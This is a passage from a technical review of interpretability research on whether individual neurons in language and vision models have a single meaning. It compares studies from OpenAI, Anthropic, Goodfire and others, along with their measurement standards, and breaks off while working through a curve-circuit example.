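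In 2023 a team at OpenAI automated the work of explaining neurons, in a project that Cammarata had started. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The team explained all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and about 1.7% of them scored at least 0.7, which means the explanation accounted for roughly half of the variation. Cammarata calls this the team's most generous measure, because the test passages included each neuron's strongest ones along with random ones. On random passages alone, only 0.2% of neurons scored that high.

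Correlation is a demanding standard. The explanation "mentions of rain" can be right and still score badly if the neuron's value is 8 for some mentions and 2 for others, because GPT-4 can't predict from the explanation which mentions will have the higher value. Explanations written by people also scored poorly.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues started from known features instead of neurons. They trained linear classifiers to detect each of more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, from only a few neurons in a layer. If one neuron is enough, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. They applied this method, called sparse probing, to seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one language or one kind of document. In the early layers, single neurons fired for many unrelated word combinations,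 and only the summed activations of several neurons identified a phrase such as "social security".

The early-layer result is close to what superposition predicts. It is also the opposite of the pattern in InceptionV1, where the early layers were easier to interpret than the later ones. One likely reason is that an image network starts with a small number of edge and colour patterns, whereas a language model starts with tens of thousands of tokens and has to recognise a huge number of fixed phrases made from them.

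The fourth result came from *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. A rater scored neurons and SAE features without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median SAE feature scored 12 out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, and Cammarata notes that this meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A model this small may be a poor guide to larger ones, because its 512 neurons have to do all the computation that a large model spreads over many layers.

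### The two poles of a neuron

The SwiGLU neurons of many recent models can take large negative values. The value of such a neuron is SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are linear functions of the neuron's input and SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). If g is 3, SiLU(g) is 2.86, so the neuron's value is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. The positive and negative sides are called the neuron's poles, and they can respond to quite different texts. GPT-2's nonlinearity never goes below −0.17, so its neurons have, in effect, one pole each.

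Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire audited the poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They estimate that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the percentages rough. In sets of neurons that he checked more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and he considered only strong activations.

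One neuron responds to the Titanic. Goodfire's tool also listed seemingly unrelated functions for it, but on inspection the neuron often fired because the next word was "boat". The tool had considered only the preceding text, a serious omission because the model's task is to predict what comes next. When Cammarata's team examined such seemingly unrelated functions in depth, they almost always found a similar explanation.

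Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look cleaner, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron that fires positively for tax law and negatively for football would count as two clean poles, even though it has two unrelated meanings. The toy networks sometimes stored features in opposite pairs like this, a form of superposition that an audit by pole would miss. This matters little in practice, since a neuron cannot be positive and negative at the same token and a researcher can describe each pole separately.

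### Switching off the weak activations

In the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues relied more on experiments and less on judgements of meaning. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in this kind of model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2.0 to begin with, this increase would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average.

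Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values. Tigges and colleagues locate this influence in activations above the 97th percentile at the positive end and below the 3rd at the negative end. A description that covers only those extremes may therefore cover most of what the neuron does for the model.

Tigges and colleagues also changed what a description has to explain. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, instead of asking whether the activating texts had a common topic. They then grouped activations with similar traces into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that affected the output far more than any other. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

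AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages. This is an easy test, because a random passage is rarely about anything close to the neuron's subject. For a neuron that fires on mentions of Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would score nearly as well as "Colorado". Using passages about Utah instead would make the test harder and more useful.

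The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers switched off a neuron, measured how much the model's predictions worsened, and then replaced the neuron's activations with simulated ones, generated token by token from the description alone. In passages where the neuron fires strongly, the simulated values reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that excited the neurons. Unlike the 2023 correlation score, the simulation test gives little weight to errors that don't affect the model, so it is more suitable if the aim is to explain what the model computes. However, it provides little evidence about weaker activations, and the 73% is not comparable with a correlation of 0.7.

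### What a neuron fires for and what it adds

Most early studies described a neuron by the texts that activate it, but its effect on the rest of the model is a separate question. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that later layers receive the same fixed vector from a neuron whatever activated it, so a neuron with unrelated triggers can have a single function.

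Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the answer "John" more likely. Anyone who judged the neuron only by these inputs would call it polysemantic. An automated description of its activations, the kind earlier studies relied on, does not mention "John".

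The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. A neuron that fired only for the word "Java" but promoted words about both coffee and programming would seem to have one meaning based on its inputs but two based on its output.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, which Elie describes in *J-space, open models*. A researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages this response over many texts to get a matrix J. If w is the neuron's output vector and U is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token, then U J w shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely on average.

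Shone and Dunlap used this tool and switched neurons off, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also examined two other reasons researchers had given up on neurons. First, the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Second, facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

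The 1% figure describes neurons' outputs, so it does not contradict the older finding that neurons fire for unrelated inputs. The output is arguably the better guide for predicting how the model will behave. The inputs matter more if a neuron is to serve as an alarm, because a neuron that also fires for the Gospels is of little use for detecting when a user asks about password cracking. The J-lens averages over many contexts and expresses every output as a push towards certain tokens, so it gives a poor picture of any output that later layers use differently in different contexts, or for a purpose other than choosing a word.

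### Thresholds for "one thing" and for "firing"

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how similar two responses must be to count as one job and how strong a response must be to count at all. Closely related idioms in two languages can count as one job or two. Including weaker responses widens the range of things a neuron responds to. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. The weak responses he describes are related to the strong ones.

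The threshold for strength can matter more than this reply suggests. The pentagon from the toy models shows how. Treat its two axes as neurons, let both take negative values, and count only responses stronger than 0.6:

| Pole | All responses to single features | Responses above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, positive | feature 1 (1.00), features 2 and 5 (0.31) | feature 1 |
| Neuron 1, negative | features 3 and 4 (0.81) | features 3 and 4 |
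| Neuron 2, positive | feature 2 (0.95), feature 3 (0.59) | feature 2 |
| Neuron 2, negative | feature 5 (0.95), feature 4 (0.59) | feature 5 |

Five unrelated features share two neurons, yet three of the four poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) seem to respond to only one feature. Checking each pole's strong activations separately would therefore make the layer look 75% monosemantic.

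The ablation experiment answers this objection better than the audit does. Suppose that only feature 3 is present, so the two neurons have the values −0.809 and 0.588. Setting the weaker one to zero leaves (−0.809, 0). Feature 4 would leave the same values, so the two features become indistinguishable. If a model relied heavily on codes like this, removing its weak activations should do serious damage. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing 92.2% of them did little damage. The pentagon is an extreme case with only two neurons, and removing weak activations might do less damage to a code spread over thousands. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that weak activations carry a large hidden share of the computation in this model.

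### More neurons per token in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether that result holds elsewhere. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token.

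Dense models needed a much larger share of their neurons than Goodfire's 7.8%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size in all four dense families, but the total number of neurons grew much faster, so larger models still needed more neurons per token. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. It rose sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite, over narrower ranges of size.

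Goodfire's own figure also depends on which neurons it counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, but they left another expert, which runs on every token, untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once that expert is included. If all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%.

These numbers help show how much a description of a neuron's strongest activations covers. They don't measure what a neuron means, since a model could need 286,000 neurons per token and still have one clear job for each. If the largest Gemma 3 model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on about one token in five. A neuron needed only for Colorado would be kept far less often. Either many neurons have much broader jobs than the memorable examples, or the model also depends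 on activations that a description like "Colorado" leaves out. Part of the 21.5% may come from the selection rule, which ranks neurons by strength of activation and may keep some that make no difference.

Another reason neurons look more specialised in mixture-of-experts models is that an expert's neurons run only on the tokens the router sends them, which are already partly sorted. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a simple clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar in his audits.

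The choice of texts can also affect what a neuron appears to do. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A neuron that has one function in ordinary text might have another in unusual text. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 result in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Goodfire's corpus of 10 billion tokens makes it less likely that a common second function has gone unnoticed, but it cannot rule out a rare one.

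### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Even if neurons are mostly clean, the theory of superposition could still be right about another part of the model. Linsefors expects overlapping directions in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer near full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons.

Linsefors's main reason is noise. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are present at strength 1, their combined interference with any one reading is typically about 0.016 × √100 = 0.16. A neuron with a bias of −0.5 largely removes this noise at every layer, because it outputs 0 when its feature is absent and about 0.5 when it is present. If the neurons also represented overlapping features, they could not remove the noise this way. Fifty layers that each added fresh noise of 0.16 would produce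 a total of about 0.16 × √50 = 1.1, which is more than the strength of the feature itself. A network could use some of its capacity to correct such errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

Besides the stream's greater need for compression, Linsefors cites empirical evidence from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights down into simple components. VPD found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If neurons regularly shared several unrelated functions, one would expect more components than neurons. However, VPD might merge components that should be separate, which would weaken this evidence.

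Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. The John neuron suggests how this could be possible without superposition in the neurons, since it contributes to at least two facts through a single meaning. If each fact depends on a combination of three neurons, 1,000 neurons allow about 166 million combinations, and each neuron can still have one describable role.

Toy models give mixed evidence on whether neurons can compute in superposition. One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this to an unintended mixing of the inputs. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. With a different training loss, however, a network of the same kind does seem to learn to compute in superposition, encoding each function across several neurons. So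 training can produce superposition in neurons under some conditions, but it is unclear whether language models meet them. The phrases that Gurnee and colleagues found encoded in early layers are the strongest sign that they sometimes do. Nobody seems to have re-examined those neurons by looking at what they write to the residual stream.

Anthropic's main interpretability team has not accepted the new view of neurons. In August, two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still described the neuron basis as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, because each activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They agree with Linsefors about the residual stream, and add that because so many vectors overlap there, the weights can show a strong connection between two units that never interact on real text.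 Even if every neuron represented a single feature, reading each one correctly would therefore not be enough to read the connections between them.

### Doubts about the wider claim

Cammarata's essay reached many more people than interpretability research usually does. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Several researchers thought the excitement was unjustified, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three of their reactions. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how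 the best models work, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

Potts's word "hunch" was fair in October, when the essay offered examples and rough percentages. It fits less well after November, when Tigges and colleagues published their ablations and tests and Shone and Dunlap reported results from outside Goodfire. Hilton's objection is compatible with all of this, because a model can have a million accurately labeled neurons without anyone being able to explain how they combine to produce an argument or a lie. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

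Nanda's lack of enthusiasm fits a change in his team's goals. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and others announced in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work on specific safety problems, with progress measured by experiment. Reverse-engineering is no longer the team's main goal, so better building blocks for it matter less to them.

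### Newer models, better tools or a looser standard

Cammarata contrasts his 90% with the 1.7% of 2023. The measurements differed in several respects at once:

| Measurement | Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Ordinary transformers | One rule covers 80% of the strongest activations | About 35% of neurons |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Correlation of at least 0.7, on strong and random passages | 1.7% of neurons |
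| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Correlation of at least 0.7, on random passages only | 0.2% of neurons |
| Anthropic, 2023 | One-layer transformer | 14-point rubric, weak to strong activations | Median neuron scores 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job, related offshoots allowed | About 90% of poles |

The standard alone makes a very large difference. OpenAI's figure fell to about an eighth when the team changed only the test passages. The 35% and 1.7% figures are only a year apart, and better models or tools cannot explain the gap because the later figure is lower. The 2026 audit is much closer to the 2022 ratings than to OpenAI's correlations, since it gives most weight to strong activations and requires a description instead of exact values. About 35% is therefore a fairer starting point for the comparison than 1.7%. Some of the remaining rise must also come from counting poles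 and allowing related offshoots.

Better tools account for another part. The raters of 2022 looked at each neuron only briefly, while Goodfire's agents can run experiments. *NeuronScope* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of tools. It uses several AI agents to split a neuron's activations into components, describe each one and revise the descriptions against the neuron's real behaviour. On three open language models, these descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. But the improvement came from describing many neurons in several parts, and *NeuronScope* treats those neurons as polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues might describe the same neurons as having a few modes.

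The models' own contribution is the hardest to estimate. In the SoLU study, a new nonlinearity raised the share of clear neurons from 35% to 60% under the same test, which shows that architecture can matter. The falling shares in inneratom-ai's study suggest that larger models use their neurons more selectively, though the share in Gemma 3 fell by less than half while the number of neurons grew 36-fold. Neither study compares a 2019 model with a 2026 model under the same test.

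Two experiments would help separate the causes of the change. Goodfire's agents could audit GPT-2 XL by Cammarata's standard. If they found one main function for 80% of its neurons, newer models would explain little of the change. The 2023 pipeline could score Qwen3-32B by correlation, separately for each pole. A result near 2% would mean tools and standards explain most of the change. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

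## What vision transformers show about the cause of the difference

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a token, and runs the tokens through the same kinds of attention and MLP layers as a language model. Many also have a class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image for the final output. If neurons in vision transformers are as readable as those in InceptionV1, the transformer design is probably not what makes neurons in language models hard to read. If they are much less readable, then working with images is not enough to explain why InceptionV1's neurons are easy to read.

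### Five explanations and their predictions

| Why CNN neurons looked more readable | Prediction for vision transformers |
|---|---|
| Architecture: convolution keeps features on neurons, while attention and a shared stream do not | Neurons are less clear than in a CNN with the same training images and labels |
| Training objective: a classifier needs only the features that separate its categories | Classifiers are about as clear as CNNs, and models that learn from captions or without labels are less clear |
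| Data: ImageNet contains fewer and more common features than text | Models that learn from ImageNet are about as clear as CNNs, and models that learn from broader collections are less clear |
| Size: small networks are easier to read | Clarity falls as models grow |
| Judgement: people see patterns in pictures easily, whether or not the network uses them | Units look clear at a glance, but people do badly when they have to predict activations |

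The effects of the training objective and the data are hard to separate, because researchers who replace category labels with captions usually also replace ImageNet with a much larger and more varied collection of images.

### The origin of a common claim

Papers on image models often state that vision transformers are more polysemantic than CNNs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) cites three works for this claim. Two of them, the papers by Elhage and colleagues on transformer circuits and toy models, did not measure neurons in vision transformers. The measurement comes from the third, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025).

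Dreyer and colleagues used an automated method to compare popular ImageNet classifiers. For each unit, they collected the image regions that activated it most and passed them through DINOv2, an image model that gives similar vectors to similar content. They defined a unit's clarity as the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors. To score its polysemanticity, they sorted the regions into two clusters and subtracted the similarity between the clusters from one. Units in vision transformers scored lower on clarity than units in ResNets, a family of CNNs with residual connections.

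The comparison covers only the layer just before the classifier. In a ResNet, that layer's values have passed through a ReLU, so its axes form a privileged basis. In a vision transformer, that layer is the residual stream, usually after a rescaling step, and the architecture does not give the stream a privileged basis. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the low clarity to the missing ReLU. That explanation is reasonable for this layer, but it leaves open whether the transformer's MLP neurons, which do have a nonlinearity, are also less clear than a CNN's.

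Other details differed between the two kinds of model. The method for cropping images to the relevant region did not work on transformers, so the researchers used a cruder one for them. Width may also matter. A vision transformer of the common "base" size has 768 stream dimensions, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its last layer, and Dreyer and colleagues suspect that narrow layers force features to share units. They checked their scores against human judgements only for ResNets, where the correlations were above 0.74.

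The measure also depends on which images DINOv2 represents as similar. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and car fronts. Even if it detects a V shape in both, the measure would probably still count it as polysemantic, because cat faces and car fronts are different kinds of thing. A lower clarity score could therefore mean that a unit responds to something abstract.

Two smaller pieces of evidence do little to settle what causes the difference. In the examples shown in *VisionLogic* (2025), a vision transformer tends to use more units for each visual concept than a ResNet does, but these are selected examples. *PURE* (2024) used a similar clustering method on 2,048 neurons of a CNN and found a few hundred that split into clearly different groups, but it left the comparison between architectures for future work.

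### People's predictions for nine models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested people instead. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check. The transformer units came from the MLP layers, which makes this study more relevant to neurons than Dreyer and colleagues' study.

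Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model when the example images were photographs. The vision transformer and ConvNeXt both scored below GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), but most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so attention cannot explain its lower score. Cammarata later judged nearly all of ConvNeXt's last-layer neurons readable, using better tools and a different standard. Model size made no visible difference, though it ranged from 6.8 million parameters in GoogLeNet to 89 million in ConvNeXt.

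Four of the nine models come close to a controlled experiment. Two are ResNet-50s and two are base-size vision transformers, with one of each trained on ImageNet labels and the other trained on 400 million captioned images through CLIP. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Neither architecture nor training made a practical difference to average readability. But in both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly more readable than units in early layers, and this trend was much weaker in the ImageNet models.

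*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with this task. Participants can sometimes choose correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine strongly exciting images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

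In the original study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The ResNet was therefore 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer 26.4, which reverses their order. However, the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Elimination left 40% of the ResNet's trials unsolved, and the strongly exciting images helped with 23 of those 40 points, or 57.5%. For the transformer, they helped with 26.4 of 46.4 points, or 57%. By this calculation the two models are about level, which counts against the idea that transformers have much messier neurons.

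The test was also easy because the new photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's activations. For the ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues made it harder by using photographs at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile instead, and people's accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th. The activations formed a single smooth distribution, so these photographs did not belong to a separate group with a different meaning. People had understood what activates the units most but little about the rest of their behaviour. The same limit applies to audits of language neurons that use only strong activations.

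### Where a feature fires and what it represents

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. In both, participants first study a feature through a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps showing where it fires in each photograph. In the localizability task, they click where they expect the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the semanticity task, they describe in words what the feature represents.

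The heat value at a click determines its score. A feature that fires in one small spot produces a very different heat map from one that fires across half the image, so the score takes the shape of the map into account. Suppose the click's heat value lies at percentile p of the image and the average heat value lies at percentile m. A click above the average scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m).

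A click on a point of average heat always scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest point scores 1. A click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 if the average is at the 70th percentile, and 0.85 if the average is at the 50th.

Descriptions receive two scores. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between the description and crops from the nine photographs. Mismatched pairs average 0.19 on this score. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

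The study compared six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for use in many tasks. Researchers used an SAE to extract features from each model's final representation and chose the three most important for each of 559 ImageNet photographs, which gave about 6,000 different features. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed the 13,400 from the 377 participants who passed the checks.

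| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (base) | Labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

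All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on every measure except confidence. Because all six models are vision transformers, architecture cannot explain most of this gap, and the likely cause is their training method or data. ViT-B's features were easier to locate than those of the smaller ViT-S and about as easy to describe, so these results don't suggest that smaller networks are easier to interpret.

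Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though its features were the hardest to locate and participants agreed least when describing them. This supports the suspicion that pictures can give people a false sense of understanding.

Two properties predicted how interpretable a model was, but accuracy on ordinary vision tasks did not. The first is locality, the degree to which a feature fires in a small part of the image. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. The second is agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset of such judgements, but between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant on another.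 Agreement about fine visual detail, such as how similar two butterflies look, did not predict interpretability.

These correlations rest on six models, and a search through many properties of so few models will turn up some strong correlations by chance. The plausibility score also favors features that fire in one spot, because it uses small crops around each feature's strongest response. The agreement score doesn't have this bias, and its correlation with locality was still high. This may be because people can see what to name when a feature fires on a dog's ear, but have to guess what the regions share when it fires on half the scene.

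### SAE features compared with raw units

Colin and colleagues assumed that raw units were polysemantic and tested only SAE features, so their six-model study provides no direct evidence about neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compares raw units with SAE features in a large CLIP vision transformer. Its monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight for pairs in which both images excite the unit. The best raw unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units. In the last layer, about 90% of the features from an SAE of that width scored higher than the original units.

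The raw units in this result were coordinates of the class token's residual stream or of the model's final output vector, not MLP neurons. Like the measurement by Dreyer and colleagues, the result concerns a part of the model where theory gives no reason to expect readable axes, so it is weaker evidence against reading units directly than it appears.

The score also penalises units that respond to every image. Suppose a unit responds with strength 1 to ten photographs of parrots and 0.5 to 990 other photographs, and that pairs of parrot photographs have similarity 0.9 while all other pairs have 0.01. The 90 ordered pairs of parrots have weight 1 each, but the other pairs have a combined weight of about 255,000, so the unit scores about 0.01. An SAE feature that responds to the same ten parrots and is zero otherwise scores 0.9. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would describe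 both as parrot detectors. A stream coordinate takes some value for every image, and the score rescales its lowest value to 0, so most images get a substantial weight.

The user study does not resolve this. In 1,000 questions, people saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, ranging from 55.7% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 93.5% for pairs with scores far apart. This validates the score as a measure of how similar the top images look, but does not test the weight it gives to weak activations. Pach and colleagues also did not use the study to compare SAE features with raw units directly.

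*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* makes a more direct comparison. The researchers rated 640 SAE features and raw units per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not, without knowing which was which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same, and both groups found the SAE features clearer in every layer. The raters saw the images and patches that excited each unit most, so weak activations cannot explain the result. But the SAEs worked on the residual stream, and the raw units again seem to be its coordinates. Linsefors, who expects clean MLP neurons and overlapping features in the stream, would predict the same outcome.

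The SAE features included detectors for colours, lines and curves, and the curve detectors together covered every angle, much as in InceptionV1. This suggests that images strongly influence which features a network learns, while the architecture affects where those features appear in the network and whether a single unit represents each one.

### The choice of images

Any of these results could change with a different set of images, just as a description of a language neuron may fail on unusual text. For language models, testingthewaters proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. A good description should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

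The same concern applies at least as strongly to image models, because most of the studies above used ImageNet. Comparable tests would use medical scans, screenshots, diagrams or noise. InceptionV1 learned only from ImageNet, so its neurons are unlikely to have a second function that ImageNet photographs never reveal. CLIP learned from a far wider range of pictures. One of its neurons might respond both to cats and to a kind of chart, but a test on ImageNet would reveal only the response to cats.

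Hidden functions of this kind would make foundation models look clearer than they are, so they cannot explain why Colin and colleagues found the opposite. The dataset might explain it in another way, because some features of a foundation model may represent distinctions that ImageNet photographs barely show. Nine such photographs would then give people a poor idea of the feature. Repeating the study with images from each model's own training data would test this.

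The labels also matter when the images stay the same. Dreyer and colleagues trained four CNNs on one small set of images, once to separate animals from objects and once to separate 26 classes. Clarity was higher with 26 classes in all four, rising from 29.8% to 44.3% in a ResNet-50, the opposite of what we would expect if a narrow task produced cleaner neurons. But the polysemanticity score also rose in three of the four. With more categories to separate, neurons seem to respond to more specific things, but sometimes to more than one of them. The number of categories therefore has no simple effect on readability, at least in small experiments with CNNs.

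### How the explanations stand

Architecture explains less of the difference than is commonly claimed. When people judged MLP neurons, vision transformers did about as well as CNNs, and the large differences appeared when researchers read coordinates of the residual stream. The mistake of reading those coordinates instead of MLP neurons cannot explain why language neurons looked unclear, however, because the early studies of language models did examine MLP neurons. The human test also does not rule out a smaller effect of architecture, since it was easy and covered only about 84 units per model. Colin and colleagues cite later automated measurements in which models differed mainly in how many very unclear units they had, a difference that an average over a small sample could miss.

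Within the range tested, there is little evidence that model size explains the difference, although the largest of those nine models was far smaller than the language models in the 2026 studies. There is more support for the idea that pictures invite overconfident judgements. Participants did well on extreme examples but much worse on slightly less extreme ones, and their confidence in DINOv2 was misplaced. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that images are harder to interpret than text because text comes in discrete tokens and the content of an image does not. These ideas could both be true, since people can quickly see an explanation in a picture and still find it difficult to say exactly what the explanation covers.

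Training objective and data are still the most likely causes of a real difference inside the networks, but the studies do not separate their effects. The foundation models in the six-model study differed from the supervised models in both objective and data, as did the CLIP models in the earlier study, where average readability hardly changed. To separate them, researchers could train one vision transformer design on the same photographs with labels, with captions and with neither, repeat this on a broader collection, and have people judge the MLP neurons each time.

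Vision transformers give one hint that data matters more than architecture. Raters found early-layer features easier to interpret than middle-layer features once they could see the individual patch that excited a feature as well as the whole image. In language models, which have nearly the same architecture, the early-layer neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined mixed unrelated features. This fits the idea that the many fixed phrases of text crowd a model's first layers more than colours and edges do. The hint is weak because the image study rated SAE features and residual-stream coordinates, while Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons.

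## Reading a circuit from the weights

Understanding a network takes more than describing each neuron, because much of the computation lies in the connections between neurons. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared knowing only what each neuron represents to having a program that lists variables such as "is_curve" and "is_car" without the formula for each one. Reading the weights supplies those formulas. A circuit is a group of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

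In InceptionV1, researchers have read several circuits almost directly from the weights. This is harder in a transformer, because attention recalculates for each text how strongly one position affects another.

### How InceptionV1 assembles a curve

The curve detectors in layer mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Each connection from an early curve detector to a later one is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, called a kernel. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the kernel trace the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later neuron therefore fires when the early one fires at successive points along the curve. If the early detector responds most strongly to the opposite orientation, the weights along the same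 path are negative.

As a simplified, invented example, suppose the later neuron detects arches and its path covers five of the 25 positions. The weights from an early arch detector are +1 at those five positions, the weights from an early cup (upside-down arch) detector are −1 there, and all other weights are zero. The later neuron's bias is −2.

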